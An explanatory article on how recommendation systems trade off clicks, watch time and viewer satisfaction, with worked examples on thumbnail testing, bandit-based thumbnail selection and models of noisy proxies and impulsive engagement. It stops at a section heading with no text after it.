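# Trading off objectives in ranking systems: clicks, watch time and satisfaction

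## What a ranking system optimises, and why one measure is not enough

A ranking system sets the order in which an app or website shows items such as videos on a homepage, posts in a feed or products in a shop. There are far more items than anyone will scroll through, so the order largely determines what people see. On big platforms, the system predicts how a particular person would respond to each item (open it, watch six minutes of it, like it, hide it), combines those predictions into a single ranking score, and sorts the items by that score.

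Someone has to decide what that number should represent. An objective is a quantity that the builders want to raise or keep above a floor. For example, they might want to raise minutes watched without letting likes fall below their current level. YouTube gives its recommender the goals of helping each viewer find videos they want to watch and maximising long-term satisfaction. Satisfaction is the viewer's own judgement that an item was worth the time, which server logs don't record. Platforms therefore rely on proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what they care about, as minutes watched stand in for enjoyment. Every proxy is wrong in some cases, but different proxies tend to be wrong in different cases, which is the main reason to predict several of them.

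Most of the arithmetic starts from the impression, which is one showing of an item's title and thumbnail (the small preview picture) to one person. YouTube counts an impression when at least half of the thumbnail is visible for more than a second. Click-through rate (CTR) is clicks divided by impressions, so 50 clicks from 1,000 impressions is a CTR of 5%. Watch time per click is the average number of minutes people watch after clicking. Multiplying the two gives watch time per impression. With a CTR of 5% and 8 minutes per click, this is 0.4 minutes, or 24 seconds, averaged over all impressions, including those that people scrolled past.

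YouTube moved from one proxy to the next as it found each one inadequate. By its own account, the company learned in 2011 that a click does not mean that someone watched. A tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights might click on a promising thumbnail and find a person in a bedroom talking about the match. In 2012 YouTube added watch time to its recommendations, and kept it even though views immediately fell by 20%. Later it concluded that viewers got little value from some of the time they spent watching, and began asking them to rate videos in surveys. The fall in views shows how much a change of objective can reduce the previous measure of success. It doesn't show that viewers were happier afterwards, and the account gives no satisfaction figure for that change.

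### One request through four stages

*Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a paper on YouTube's ranking, describes four stages that follow when a viewer opens a video app's homepage.

Candidate generation, the first stage, cuts the whole catalogue, which may hold billions of items, down to a short list using methods that run in a fraction of a second. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system* describes this stage for Facebook's short videos. The system collects reels from accounts the person follows and reels similar to those they recently interacted with, then a lightweight model keeps roughly 10 to 100 of them. Later stages cannot recover a discarded item, whatever objective they use.

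A multi-task model then predicts several behaviours for each candidate, for example 0.4 expected minutes of watching, a 2% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance that the viewer hides the video. Meta publishes ten of the predictions it makes for a reel. Six concern watching, such as how long the person watches, whether they reach the end and whether they go on to the next reel. The other four are clicking to open the reel in full screen, liking it, and two negative responses, hiding it and asking to see less of its kind. Other services predict much less. *DRanker* (2026), the model that orders titles on the Disney+ homepage, has two outputs, an engagement score and an expected length of engagement.

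The system then combines the predictions for each item into a ranking score. The simplest score is the weighted sum w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ, where s₁ to sₖ are the predictions and each weight w sets how much one prediction counts. The weights therefore set the trade-off between objectives. With weights of 1 on expected minutes, 5 on the chance of a like and −50 on the chance of a hide, the video above scores 0.40 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.45. According to Wu and colleagues, most deployed systems, including those of Meta, Pinterest and Kuaishou, use a hand-designed formula at this stage.

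The earlier stages score each item separately, so a list sorted by those scores can easily open with five videos from one channel. Re-ranking, the final stage, adjusts the list as a whole. *E2E-GRec* (2025) names diversity, fairness and monetisation as the usual business objectives of re-ranking.

Real systems are more complicated than this. *UniRec* (2026) describes a cascade that predicts behaviours and combines the predictions into a score twice, first in a "pre-ranking" stage over a larger pool and again in the ranking stage. A video that would do well in the ranking stage can therefore be eliminated in pre-ranking. Some newer designs drop the cascade. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) replaces it with one model, but that model still produces a score for each task and adds the scores up with fixed weights, so its designers still have to decide how much each behaviour should count.

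### What each signal captures and misses

| Signal | What it captures | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Click | The title and thumbnail appealed | Whether the item kept their promise |
| Watch time | Attention that outlasted the opening | Why the person stayed; it also depends on the video's length |
| Like | Active approval | Satisfied people who never press the button |
| Share | The item seemed worth passing on | Whether the sharer enjoyed it; some people share everything |
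| Comment | A reaction strong enough to write down | Whether it was delight or anger |
| "Not interested" | A plain refusal | Whether the topic, the channel or this one video was at fault |
| Survey answer | The viewer's own judgement | Almost all viewings, since answers are rare |
| Return visit | Whether the app was worth coming back to | Which item deserves the credit; it also arrives late |

An item's click-through rate (CTR) depends as much on the audience as on the item. YouTube's *Decoding CTR & impressions in your Analytics* gives creators the example of a video that starts with 10,000 impressions, mostly among loyal fans, and a CTR of 9%. A week later it has 100,000 impressions and its CTR has fallen to 3.5%, although clicks have risen from 900 to 3,500. The CTR fell because the newer viewers, who clicked about 2.9% of the time, had less reason to care about the channel.

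Watch time is an imperfect measure of preference because it doesn't show why someone watched and it depends on the video's length. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, points out that a person may finish a video because they enjoy it, because it frightens them, or because they want to check whether it is true, and the watch time is the same in each case. Length matters too. If someone watches 30 seconds of a 60-second video and all of a 10-second clip, the longer video gets three times the watch time, but the clip gets twice the completion ratio, which is the share of the video watched. Neither measure reliably shows which one the viewer preferred. Chang, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Mend the Measurement Gap*, a study of YouTube Shorts, use "measurement gap" to mean the difference between the behaviour a recommender observes and the preference behind it.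 They note that even a short watch is ambiguous because the viewer may have disliked the video, got what they wanted quickly, or been looking for something else.

Likes and follows are more informative, but they are sparse and people differ in how they use them. *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared groups of users on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform. New users followed accounts at more than twice the rate of the most active users (0.33 against 0.14 on a normalised scale), so giving follows the same weight for everyone would overrate whatever new users watch. People tended to show satisfaction with film and television clips by watching longer, and with music by liking, following and collecting.

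Negative buttons should be the clearest signal of all, but they only help to the extent that the ranking score gives weight to them. Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs as they think* (2026) relays complaints from users who click "not interested" and keep getting videos they don't want, though this evidence is anecdotal.

Survey answers come closest to measuring satisfaction. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) finds that they are extremely sparse but correlate strongly with what people do after seeing a video, so behaviour is useful evidence too. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that the company's older rules for inferring people's interests had a precision of 48.3% when checked against survey answers, meaning that fewer than half of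 the videos they marked as a true interest really were. The platforms and the questions differ, but the two findings don't have to conflict. A signal can track satisfaction well over millions of viewings and still be a poor guide to any single viewing, which is the level at which a ranking system has to make its decisions.

The signals often disagree. *CLEAR* (2026), a system that represents interests in plain language, compares Instagram Reels recommendations that it attributed to such interests with other recommendations. The attributed ones had a higher like rate (11.55% against 9.90%), but they had 10% less viewing time per impression, and viewers skipped them within three seconds slightly more often. The comparison is descriptive, so a difference in the kind or length of the videos could explain part of the result. A similar split appeared when He and colleagues changed a live system.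 Models that had looked better on both watch time and interactions in offline evaluation raised watch time once deployed, but interactions fell.

### Three videos in three different orders

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the conflict. A ranking system has to choose one of three tennis videos for the top of a viewer's homepage. Video A has a shocking headline about match point but shows someone talking in a bedroom. Video B is a long compilation of rallies that people leave running. Video C is a short lesson on the serve.

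| Video | CTR | Watch time per click | Watch time per impression | Predicted survey rating (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, shocking headline | 10% | 1 min | 0.10 min | 2.1 |
| B, long compilation | 5% | 9 min | 0.45 min | 3.4 |
| C, short lesson | 4% | 5 min | 0.20 min | 4.6 |

The order is A, B, C by CTR; B, C, A by expected watch time per impression; and C, B, A by predicted rating, so each video ranks first on one measure. The three measures roughly match YouTube's categories of video performance signals: appeal, engagement and satisfaction. The click rates are ordinary, since half of all channels and videos have a CTR between 2% and 10%, according to YouTube's *Impressions & click-through-rate FAQs*. The same page explains that creators can recognise clickbait, a title or thumbnail that promises more than the item delivers, by its high CTR and low average view duration.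 Video A fits this pattern.

Dropping A from the top is the easy part. Over 1,000 impressions it earns 100 clicks and 100 minutes, where B earns 50 clicks and 450 minutes and leaves people happier. Few would defend A on anything but clicks. B against C is harder. Putting C first costs 10 clicks and 250 minutes per 1,000 impressions, and in return the people who do watch rate what they saw 1.2 points higher. Is that a good exchange? More data would sharpen the numbers without answering the question, because the answer depends on how many minutes a point of satisfaction is worth. (None of the three videos beats another on every measure, so all of them lie on what engineers call the Pareto front.)

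Sorting by the rating alone does not work either, because the rating reflects only people who clicked and watched. A video that one person in a thousand opens and adores would rank at the top of every homepage. Any usable score has to combine the measures, and the same predictions can produce many different orders depending on the combination. The designers of a ranking system have to choose one of these orders and be able to defend it.

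### Placement and presentation

In the example, the trade-off was over which video gets which position. Positions are scarce, so when the platform moves one video up, it has to move another down. A video can do well by its own channel's standards and still get few impressions, because YouTube ranks it against everything else the viewer might watch.

Changing how a single video is presented can also trade clicks for watch time. Suppose the creator of video A replaces the shocking headline with an honest one, such as "My thoughts on match point". CTR falls from 10% to 6%, but the people who now click want to hear someone talk about tennis, so they stay for 3 minutes instead of 1. Watch time per impression rises from 0.10 to 0.18 minutes. The video and its place in the list haven't changed, but the prediction model now has different behaviour to learn from, so the placement may change at the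 next request.

The creator usually makes this choice and can inform it with an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen groups different versions and compares the results. YouTube's *A/B test titles & thumbnails* describes a tool that compares up to three versions of a video's title or thumbnail and picks the winner by watch time.

*Billion-Scale Thumbnail Optimization for Uncurated Short-Form Videos via Multi-Armed Bandits* (Han, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that chooses thumbnails for short videos whose creators supplied none. The system picks a frame immediately after the ranking stage, when the choice of videos is already final, so that a frame does not get credit for a good position. In a live experiment, it raised "satisfied CTR" by 1.72% over a default frame from the middle of the video. That metric has a proprietary formula but reflects prolonged watching and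 positive actions such as likes and saves, so a frame that drew clicks and then lost the viewer would gain little.

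## Testing a thumbnail: clicks against watch time

A thumbnail affects how many people click on a video. It also affects which people click and what they expect to find, and therefore how long they stay. Watch time per impression takes in both effects:

watch time per impression = CTR × watch time per click

A more enticing thumbnail often raises the click-through rate but lowers the average watch time per click, so a creator needs to know which changes more.

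### Three thumbnails for one video

Suppose a creator has a video about repairing a bicycle wheel and three possible thumbnails for it. Thumbnail A shows the wheel, B shows a wrecked bicycle, and C shows a cyclist flying over the handlebars in a crash that isn't in the video. The figures in this example are invented.

| Thumbnail | CTR | Watch time per click | Clicks per 1,000 impressions | Minutes per 1,000 impressions |
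| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, the wheel | 4% | 5 min | 40 | 200 |
| B, the wrecked bicycle | 6% | 3 min | 60 | 180 |
| C, the crash | 8% | 3 min | 80 | 240 |

B gets 20 more clicks than A but 20 fewer minutes of watch time. To match A's 200 minutes with 60 clicks, B would need 200 ÷ 60 = 3.33 minutes per click, or 3 minutes 20 seconds, which is 20 seconds more than it gets. The same calculation works for any pair of thumbnails. If a new one multiplies the CTR by r, total watch time falls only if watch time per click drops below 1/r of its old value. B raised the CTR by half, so watch time per click could have dropped by a third without reducing the total, but it dropped by 40%.

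C has twice A's CTR, so it needs 2.5 minutes of watch time per click to match A's total. It gets 3 minutes, so it beats A on both clicks and total watch time. A test based on either measure would pick C, the most misleading of the three thumbnails.

Now suppose the creator could find out which minutes viewers thought worthwhile, and the answer was 80% of A's minutes and 50% of C's. A would then lead by 160 worthwhile minutes to 120. C would need a worthwhile share of two-thirds to draw level. (YouTube estimates something similar with surveys and calls it "valued watch time".)

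Total watch time reveals the problem with B but not with C because disappointed viewers still add to it. If a misleading thumbnail keeps all 40 of A's viewers for their five minutes and also draws 40 people who give up after one minute, the total rises from 200 minutes to 240, because the 40 wasted minutes count like any others. The total falls only when the new thumbnail drives away people who would have stayed, or shortens their visits. B must have done one or the other, because A's audience alone would have supplied 200 minutes.

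Counting only worthwhile minutes doesn't fully solve this problem. In the hypothetical case, A's original viewers still contribute their 160 worthwhile minutes, so the misleading thumbnail would score the same as the honest one. To penalize it for the wasted minutes, the platform would have to estimate what those 40 people would have done if they hadn't clicked, which is the idea behind lift.

### YouTube's change of 2012

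YouTube's recommendations once favoured thumbnails like B. In *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos*, a March 2012 post for creators, the company explained that it had been recommending videos based on how many clicks they received. It compared this to suggesting a television show because many people had briefly flipped to the channel. From the following week, watch time would become the main signal, although clicks would still count.

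Some uploaders had learned to exploit the older system. The best known were the "reply girls", women who posted responses to popular videos, copied those videos' tags so that their own videos would appear beside them, and used their cleavage as the thumbnail. In a WNYC Studios interview, the presenter Bob Garfield described a viewer who clicks on such a video, finds someone babbling, and leaves after four seconds of a two-minute clip. A click-based system counts that visit as a success. Cristos Goodrow, an engineering director at YouTube, agreed that the new system would treat the early exit as a sign of low engagement, which would affect whether the video was shown again.

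Goodrow told the programme that misleading thumbnails were a broader problem and that YouTube had been working on the change since the previous year, so it would be wrong to treat the reply girls as its cause.

A few months later, Meyerson, the company's head of communications with creators, explained the change more fully in *YouTube Now*. The earlier features aimed to drive views, so they rewarded videos that attracted clicks. The new ones favoured videos that increased the time a viewer would spend on YouTube, counting later videos as well as the next one. This differs from the watch time in the table above. A five-minute video that leads to another twenty minutes of viewing could beat a ten-minute video after which people close the app. YouTube therefore warned creators that they could not reliably gain recommendations by shortening their videos to improve retention or padding them to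 collect minutes.

Views fell immediately after the change, by 20% according to YouTube's later disclosure, and the 2012 post reports an immediate rise in total watch time. If both statements cover the same viewing, the average view became at least 25% longer, since the same minutes spread over 80% of the views give 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many minutes per view. Business Insider cites the company's figure that watch time grew 50% a year in the years that followed. That is weaker evidence of the change's effect, because a growing audience and catalogue would also have added minutes.

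Meyerson interpreted the extra watching as a sign that viewers were happier, and pointed out that it also meant more revenue for creators. Thumbnail C shows why the inference about happiness is unreliable, and YouTube's later use of surveys suggests that the company came to agree.

### Do clicks still bring views?

The economist Linus Wilson used the click-through rate (CTR) figures that YouTube began giving creators in 2018 to test whether watch time had displaced clicks as a factor in a video's success. In *Clickbait Works! The secret to getting views with the YouTube algorithm* (2019), he found that new videos with a higher CTR got significantly more views, while audience retention and watch time per view had little or no association with views. He estimated that the marginal benefit of CTR was between 71 and 318 times that of watch time per view. The journal version, *The relative importance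 of click-through rates (CTR) versus watch time* (2022), reports the same pattern, using linear regressions on new releases with views per subscriber as the outcome.

This is weaker evidence for clickbait than the first title implies. Views from impressions equal impressions multiplied by CTR, so CTR is part of the outcome it is supposed to predict. Suppose YouTube ignored CTR and gave two videos 100,000 impressions each. A video with a CTR of 4% would get 4,000 views and one with 8% would get 8,000, so CTR would predict views very well in a regression. A study of what the recommendation system favours would need to use impressions as the outcome.

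The ratio of 71 to 318 is also hard to interpret, because it compares a unit of CTR with a unit of watch time and would change if either were measured differently. And a high CTR may come from an honest thumbnail on a subject that many people care about. Wilson also found that videos on trending or newsworthy topics got more views, and a popular topic could easily raise both CTR and views. His results support the usual advice that a video needs clicks to get views, but they don't show whether a misleading thumbnail would do better than an honest one on the same video.

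### YouTube's test for creators

Showing different thumbnails for the same video to randomly chosen viewers answers that question much more directly, because the topic and quality stay fixed. In June 2024, YouTube began rolling out such a test, then called "Test & Compare", to channels with its advanced features (YouTube, 2024), and in 2025 it extended the test to titles. Creators had run more than 40 million of these experiments by autumn 2026, according to YouTube's Aparna Pappu, quoted in *Next Year, YouTube Will Allow Testing Different Versions of the Same Video* (Heer, 2026).

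A creator uploads up to three thumbnails, titles or combinations of the two. YouTube divides the audience into groups of roughly equal size and tests all the versions at the same time. It always shows each account the same version, so that nobody clicks twice on what looks like two different videos. It may also show the default version to a small control group, which it leaves out of the calculation. The test ends when one version has a significantly higher share of watch time, or after two weeks.

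With groups of equal size, a version's share is presumably its minutes divided by the total minutes for all versions. In the bicycle example, A's share in a test against B would be 200 ÷ 380 = 52.6%. With C included, the shares would be 32.3% for A, 29.0% for B and 38.7% for C. YouTube uses watch time because it reflects both whether people click and how long they stay, and says that a creator who focuses on CTR may drift into clickbait and lose retention. That reasoning holds for B, but C would win the test.

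YouTube reports one of three verdicts:

- **Winner** means that one version clearly outperformed the others and the difference is statistically significant. YouTube then shows it to everyone.
- **Performed Same** means that the versions did about equally well, and the creator can pick whichever they prefer.
- **Inconclusive** means that the test found no strong statistical difference. The version the creator uploaded first becomes the default.

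YouTube's definitions of "Performed Same" and "Inconclusive" overlap, but "Performed Same" is more informative because it suggests that any difference is small. An inconclusive test may have had too few impressions to detect even a large difference. Because YouTube defaults to the first upload when no version wins, it makes sense to upload the most accurate version first.

A watch-time test usually needs more impressions than a CTR test, because most impressions yield no watch time and a few yield a lot. A and B differ in CTR by two percentage points, and about 1,900 impressions of each would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. They differ in watch time by only 0.02 minutes per impression. Detecting that difference with the same reliability would take about 59,000 impressions of each, assuming that viewing times follow an exponential distribution,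 whose standard deviation equals its mean. A creator who checks the early figures will therefore see that B is ahead on clicks long before they can tell that A is ahead on watch time.

Tools from other companies sometimes pick a different winner. Many optimise for CTR, which is enough to reverse the order of A and B. Many also run the versions one after another, so later versions typically reach fewer loyal viewers and more newcomers.

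A sequential test can pick the wrong thumbnail even when the other has a higher CTR in every group of viewers. Suppose thumbnail X has a CTR of 8% among subscribers and 3% among other viewers, while thumbnail Y has 10% and 4%. The tool shows X in the first week, when 80% of impressions go to subscribers, and records a CTR of 7.0%. It shows Y in the second week, when only 20% of impressions go to subscribers, and records 5.2%. X wins, although Y did better in both groups. If the tool had tested both thumbnails at the same time, it would have shown them to the same mix of viewers and Y would have won.

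Even a concurrent test measures only the responses of viewers who see the video while the test runs. YouTube suggests testing a new video immediately to learn about the core audience, then again at least 72 hours after publication to learn about more casual viewers. It also recommends starting with large differences, such as another layout, because a test of two similar thumbnails may never produce a winner. Changing the title or thumbnail during a test stops it, and if one image is below 720p, YouTube reduces all of them to 480p.

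YouTube plans to extend testing to the video itself. Heer reports that from 2027 creators will be able to compare up to three cuts of a video to see which opening works best, if an automated check finds the cuts similar enough. This would test watch time per click, the other factor in the identity, because a different opening can change it while the thumbnail and title stay the same. Heer expects many viewers to dislike learning that other people saw a different version. *Neal Mohan bets YouTube's future on brand deals and 35-country affiliates* (Rijo, 2026) reports a fear among creators that such tools will remove what makes a channel distinctive.

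The thumbnail test does not cover Shorts, YouTube's short vertical videos. PPC Land points out that people watch most Shorts in a feed without thumbnails, although thumbnails do appear on the homepage and channel pages. YouTube let members of its Partner Program upload custom thumbnails for Shorts in July 2026 and opened the option to all users in November (Hutchinson, 2026, *YouTube enables custom Shorts thumbnails*). But many people who upload short videos never choose a thumbnail, and nobody will set up a separate test for each of billions of clips.

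### Choosing thumbnails automatically

The Google system that Han and colleagues describe tests thumbnails without the creator's involvement. It treats each video as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must keep choosing among slot machines with unknown odds. Here the machines are candidate frames, and playing one means showing it to a viewer. A bandit algorithm shows the better frames more often as evidence arrives, whereas an even three-way A/B test shows two-thirds of the audience an inferior version until the test ends.

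When someone uploads a short video without a custom thumbnail, the system picks candidate thumbnails from the video's own frames. It divides the video into segments of equal length, samples frames from each, and discards any with severe blur or compression faults. A model then scores the remaining frames for visual appeal. The engineers trained this model on successful thumbnails that creators had chosen. The bad examples were unsafe or degraded frames and random frames that looked very different from the creator's choice. After safety and policy checks, the best frame from each segment becomes a candidate, which leaves fewer than ten per video.

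A thumbnail taken from a frame of the video can't show a crash that isn't in the video, but it can still mislead viewers by showing the one exciting second of a dull video.

Each candidate has an unknown success rate θ, the probability that showing it leads to a successful visit. The system represents its uncertainty about θ with a Beta distribution, a curve over the values between 0 and 1. The curve has two parameters, α and β, and its average is α ÷ (α + β). Beta(1, 1) is flat, making every success rate equally plausible before any data arrive. After n impressions with y successes, the new curve is Beta(α + y, β + n − y). The update needs only addition, which matters when a system has billions of videos to update.

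To choose a frame, the system draws one random value from each candidate's curve and shows the frame with the highest draw. This method is called Thompson sampling. Suppose frame 1 has had 30 successes in 500 impressions and frame 2 has had 4 in 100. Starting from flat curves, they now have Beta(31, 471), with an average of 6.2%, and Beta(5, 97), with an average of 4.9%. Frame 1 looks better, but frame 2 has much less evidence, so its curve is wider and it will produce the higher draw in a little over a quarter of requests. Those impressions will narrow frame 2's curve, making it appear less and less often if it really is worse, but giving it a chance to recover if its early results were bad luck.

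The engineers decided against a common alternative, the upper confidence bound method, which always shows the frame with the highest optimistic estimate. Feedback arrives with a delay, so during a surge in traffic that method would show everyone the same frame until the next batch of data came in, whereas random draws keep several frames in use.

The system can group frames by visual quality score and base each frame's starting curve on its group's past success rate, instead of using a flat curve. If frames in one group have succeeded 6% of the time and the engineers want that record to count as much as 50 impressions, they set α = 0.06 × 50 = 3 and β = 0.94 × 50 = 47. A group with a 3% record would start from 1.5 and 48.5. The better-looking frame gets more of the early impressions, but a few hundred real impressions are enough to outweigh the starting values.

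Protection against clickbait depends almost entirely on how success is defined. Han and colleagues count a "qualified discovery visit" or sustained playback as 1, and an immediate skip or an ignored impression as 0. For example, 10% of people might click a lurid frame and 30% of those keep watching, while 6% click a plainer frame and 70% of those keep watching. A bandit rewarded for clicks would favor the lurid frame. The same algorithm rewarded for sustained playback would favor the plainer one, because its success rate is 4.2%, compared with 3.0% for the lurid frame.

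This reward is either 0 or 1, so a viewer who barely passes the threshold counts as much as one who watches to the end. A thumbnail that keeps people curious just long enough to pass the threshold would do well, as thumbnail C did.

In the first live experiment, the engineers used flat starting curves and showed the bandit's choices to a small share of users, while a control group saw the old default frame. The experiment ran for weeks, and the comparison used the latest seven days. The table gives the main results and those of two variants, with each change relative to the baseline in the first column.

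| Version and baseline | Satisfied CTR | Satisfied engagement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thompson sampling, against the default frame | +1.72% | +3.23% |
| Random choice among candidates, against the default frame | −0.86% | −0.97% |
| Tuned starting curves and reward, against the first Thompson version | +0.11% | +0.16% (not significant) |

Random choice did worse than the default frame, so variety alone does not explain the bandit's gain; it had to learn which frames worked. Improving the quality model and using it to pick one fixed frame per video helped much less, raising every metric by less than 0.1%. The paper presents quality-based starting curves as a core innovation, but they were added after the launch, together with a reward that gave more weight to recent behaviour, so the +0.11% gain reflects both changes. That gain came mainly from newly uploaded videos, where the starting curves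 should help most.

The effect is small per impression. If 50 in every 1,000 impressions led to a satisfied click before, a rise of 1.72% adds less than one more. Over billions of videos, that is still a large number of visits, and the system needed no extra computing resources and added no delay. The gains grew during the experiment as traffic shifted to the better frames, and jumped again after the full launch. A bandit learns faster with more traffic, so a trial on a few per cent of users can underestimate its benefit. To avoid this bias in the later comparison, the engineers gave the baseline as much traffic as the new version.

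The experiment shows convincingly that people stayed and reacted more often. It is less certain that they were more satisfied, despite the names of the metrics. The composite metrics are proprietary, and they reflect behaviour close to what the bandit already optimises. An independent check of satisfaction would need survey answers from both groups, and Han and colleagues report none.

### Comparing the picture with the video

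The system picks one distribution over frames per video for the whole audience, and Han and colleagues name personalisation as a next step. In *What Would You Click?*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) generate a separate thumbnail for each person. A travel video's thumbnail might show scenery to someone who likes landscapes and street food to someone else. Their method finds the frames that best match a person's history, then uses an image generator to edit the top frame with details from the others.

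Generated images can show objects that are not in the video, a risk that using real frames had removed. Zhao and colleagues therefore check each image against the source and try again if it fails. This helps prevent false pictures, but their stated aim is a higher probability of clicking and their user study measures click preference, so both address only the first factor of the identity. If an hour-long landscape video includes thirty seconds of street food, a faithful picture of the food could raise the CTR and still disappoint nearly everyone who clicked for it.

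Another approach is to train a classifier to recognise clickbait directly. *BaitRadar* (Gamage, Labib and colleagues, 2025) combines six models that examine a video's title, thumbnail, tags, comments, statistics and transcript. It correctly classified 98% of 1,400 test videos, and 94 of 100 videos from channels outside the dataset. The 98% figure is probably too high, since the labels appear to come from a list of channels and the tags alone gave 98.7% accuracy, which suggests that the detector relied partly on channel habits. The researchers tried to rule this out with 20 honest videos from a channel labelled as clickbait, and the detector passed more than 90% of them, but 20 is a small sample. Even 94% accuracy would produce many false alarms on a homepage where clickbait is uncommon. If 50 of 1,000 videos were clickbait and the detector was right 94% of the time on both kinds, it would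 catch 47 of them and wrongly flag 57 others. More data also won't help when the same video needs two different labels. Gamage and colleagues give the example of a personal video diary whose thumbnail is clear to subscribers but misleading to a newcomer. A detector's score may be useful as one more prediction in the ranking score, but it would be a poor reason to remove a video outright.

### How to read a thumbnail test

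1. Check that the versions ran at the same time on randomly chosen viewers. If they ran in sequence, compare subscribers with subscribers and newcomers with newcomers before believing the result.
2. Multiply CTR by watch time per click for each version, using the same set of impressions for both figures, and express the result as minutes per 1,000 impressions.
3. Work out the break-even point. Divide the old version's watch time per impression by the new version's CTR to get the watch time per click that the new version needs. For B this was 0.2 ÷ 0.06 = 3.33 minutes.
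4. Look at the number of impressions before reading anything into a missing winner. A few thousand can settle a large difference in CTR and still leave the difference in watch time wide open.
5. If the winner has a higher CTR and a lower watch time per click, find out what the additional viewers thought. Survey answers are best. Without them, a wave of departures in the first seconds or comments complaining about the title are reasons to distrust the win.
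6. If the video keeps attracting a new audience, repeat the test on that audience.

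## Finding out how a click objective lowers later satisfaction

A ranking system that rewards clicks promotes misleading thumbnails across a whole catalogue, and viewers may only become less satisfied weeks later, when nobody connects the drop to the ranking. This could happen in four ways. First, sorting by a noisy measure favours items that the measure overrates. Second, people click on impulse and regret it. Third, viewers who feel misled stop trusting what the app offers them. Fourth, creators make more of whatever earns impressions. Engineers need to know which of these is happening because the remedies differ. For example, a more accurate click model would reduce the noise but would also get better at finding items that people click on impulse.

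### Selection on error

Suppose that each item has a true value v, meaning the satisfaction it would give a particular viewer, and that the system can measure only a proxy p, which equals v plus an error e. Let v and e be independent, and let both follow normal distributions with a mean of zero, so that zero stands for an average item. Their variances are σv² and σe². The average value of the items whose proxy equals p is then

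E[value | proxy = p] = p × σv² ÷ (σv² + σe²)

With normal variables, the average of v at a given p lies on a straight line through zero, and the slope is the covariance of v and p divided by the variance of p. The covariance is σv², because the error is independent of v and adds nothing to it. The variance of p is the variance of v plus the variance of the error.

If both variances are 1, the slope is one half, so an item that scores 4 on the proxy has an expected value of 2 and an expected error of 2. The top item's expected error grows with the number of candidates. The best of 10 items by proxy scores about 2.2 on average, of which 1.1 is value. The best of 1,000 scores about 4.6, of which 2.3 is value, so the proxy overstates its value by 2.3. Sorting the same 1,000 items by true value would give a top item worth 3.2 on average.

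Still, 2.3 is far better than the zero that a random choice would give, and because expected value rises with the proxy, no other use of the proxy would do better. This simple kind of noise explains why the value of top-ranked items falls short of their scores, but it can't make viewers worse off than random ranking would.

Sorting by a noisy proxy does more damage when some items have noisier proxies than others. Suppose half of a catalogue has plain titles, with an error variance of 0.25, and half has sensational titles, with an error variance of 3. True value has a variance of 1 in both halves. A plain item with a proxy of 2 has an expected value of 2 ÷ 1.25 = 1.6, while a sensational item with a proxy of 4 has an expected value of 4 ÷ 4 = 1. Sorting by the proxy puts the sensational item first. About 95% of the items that score above 3 will be sensational, although the two halves are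 equally good on average.

One remedy is to multiply each proxy by its own slope before sorting. Another is to add a second proxy whose errors are unrelated to the first's. Averaging two such proxies, each with an error variance of 1, raises the value of the top-ranked of 1,000 items from 2.3 to 2.6.

For clicks, value and error may be negatively correlated rather than independent, because a creator with a weak video has more reason to exaggerate in the title. If the covariance of value and error is c, the slope becomes (σv² + c) ÷ (σv² + σe² + 2c), which is negative when c is below −σv². Items with a higher proxy would then be worse on average, and ranking by clicks would do worse than ranking at random.

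### Impulse against considered choice

People also click on things they would decline if they stopped to think, and collecting more click data doesn't reveal this. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare such a person to a party guest who empties a bowl of chips. The host might conclude that the guest wants a refill, when the guest is hoping someone will move the bowl. Like the host, the platform in their model tries to make people happy but can observe only what they do.

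The model follows a person through a stream of items, one at a time. Two parts of the person, which the paper calls system 1 and system 2, control when to stop:

- System 2 is reflective. While it remains interested, each item brings an average value of v̄ and costs W, the value of doing something else instead. After each item its interest survives with probability q, so it lasts for 1 ÷ (1 − q) items on average.
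- System 1 is impulsive. With probability m an item appeals to it, and the person moves straight on to the next item whatever system 2 wants. Kleinberg and colleagues call this probability "moreishness" and write it as p.

Once system 2 has had enough, the person remains stuck until an item fails to appeal to system 1. That takes m ÷ (1 − m) further items on average, each of which costs W and brings nothing. Adding the two phases together gives

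items per session = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + m ÷ (1 − m)

net value = (v̄ − W) ÷ (1 − q) − mW ÷ (1 − m)

System 2 also decides whether the user opens the app, and the user stays away if the expected net value is negative. The results below use v̄ = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9.

| Moreishness (m) | Items per session | Net value to the person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 (five-sixths) | 15 | 0 |
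| 0.9 | 0 | 0 (the person stays away) |

The platform sees only the middle column. As its content becomes more moreish, sessions lengthen from 10 items to 15, and then the person suddenly quits. Sessions are longest at the point where the app stops being worth opening, so that setting gives the person no net value. Better content could also have produced 15-item sessions if q rose to 14/15 and m stayed at zero, but the net value would then be 7.5. The platform cannot tell the two cases apart from session length alone.

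More engagement can be good for people in this model. Suppose that moreish content is also more enjoyable, so that v̄ = 1.5 + 0.4m. As m rises from 0 to 0.5, sessions lengthen from 10 items to 11 and net value rises from 5 to 6. Beyond that, sessions keep getting longer but net value falls. At the m that maximises engagement, about 0.9, sessions last nearly 19 items and net value is zero again.

These conclusions treat system 2's preferences as the person's real ones, which is partly a moral judgement. They also assume that people can predict how much they will benefit from a visit. Someone who underestimates their own impulsiveness would keep coming back even though the visits left them worse off, and the platform would never see the collapse. The model fits an endless feed better than a page of thumbnails, where each item needs a new click, though that click can be just as impulsive.

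### Viewers who learn to distrust

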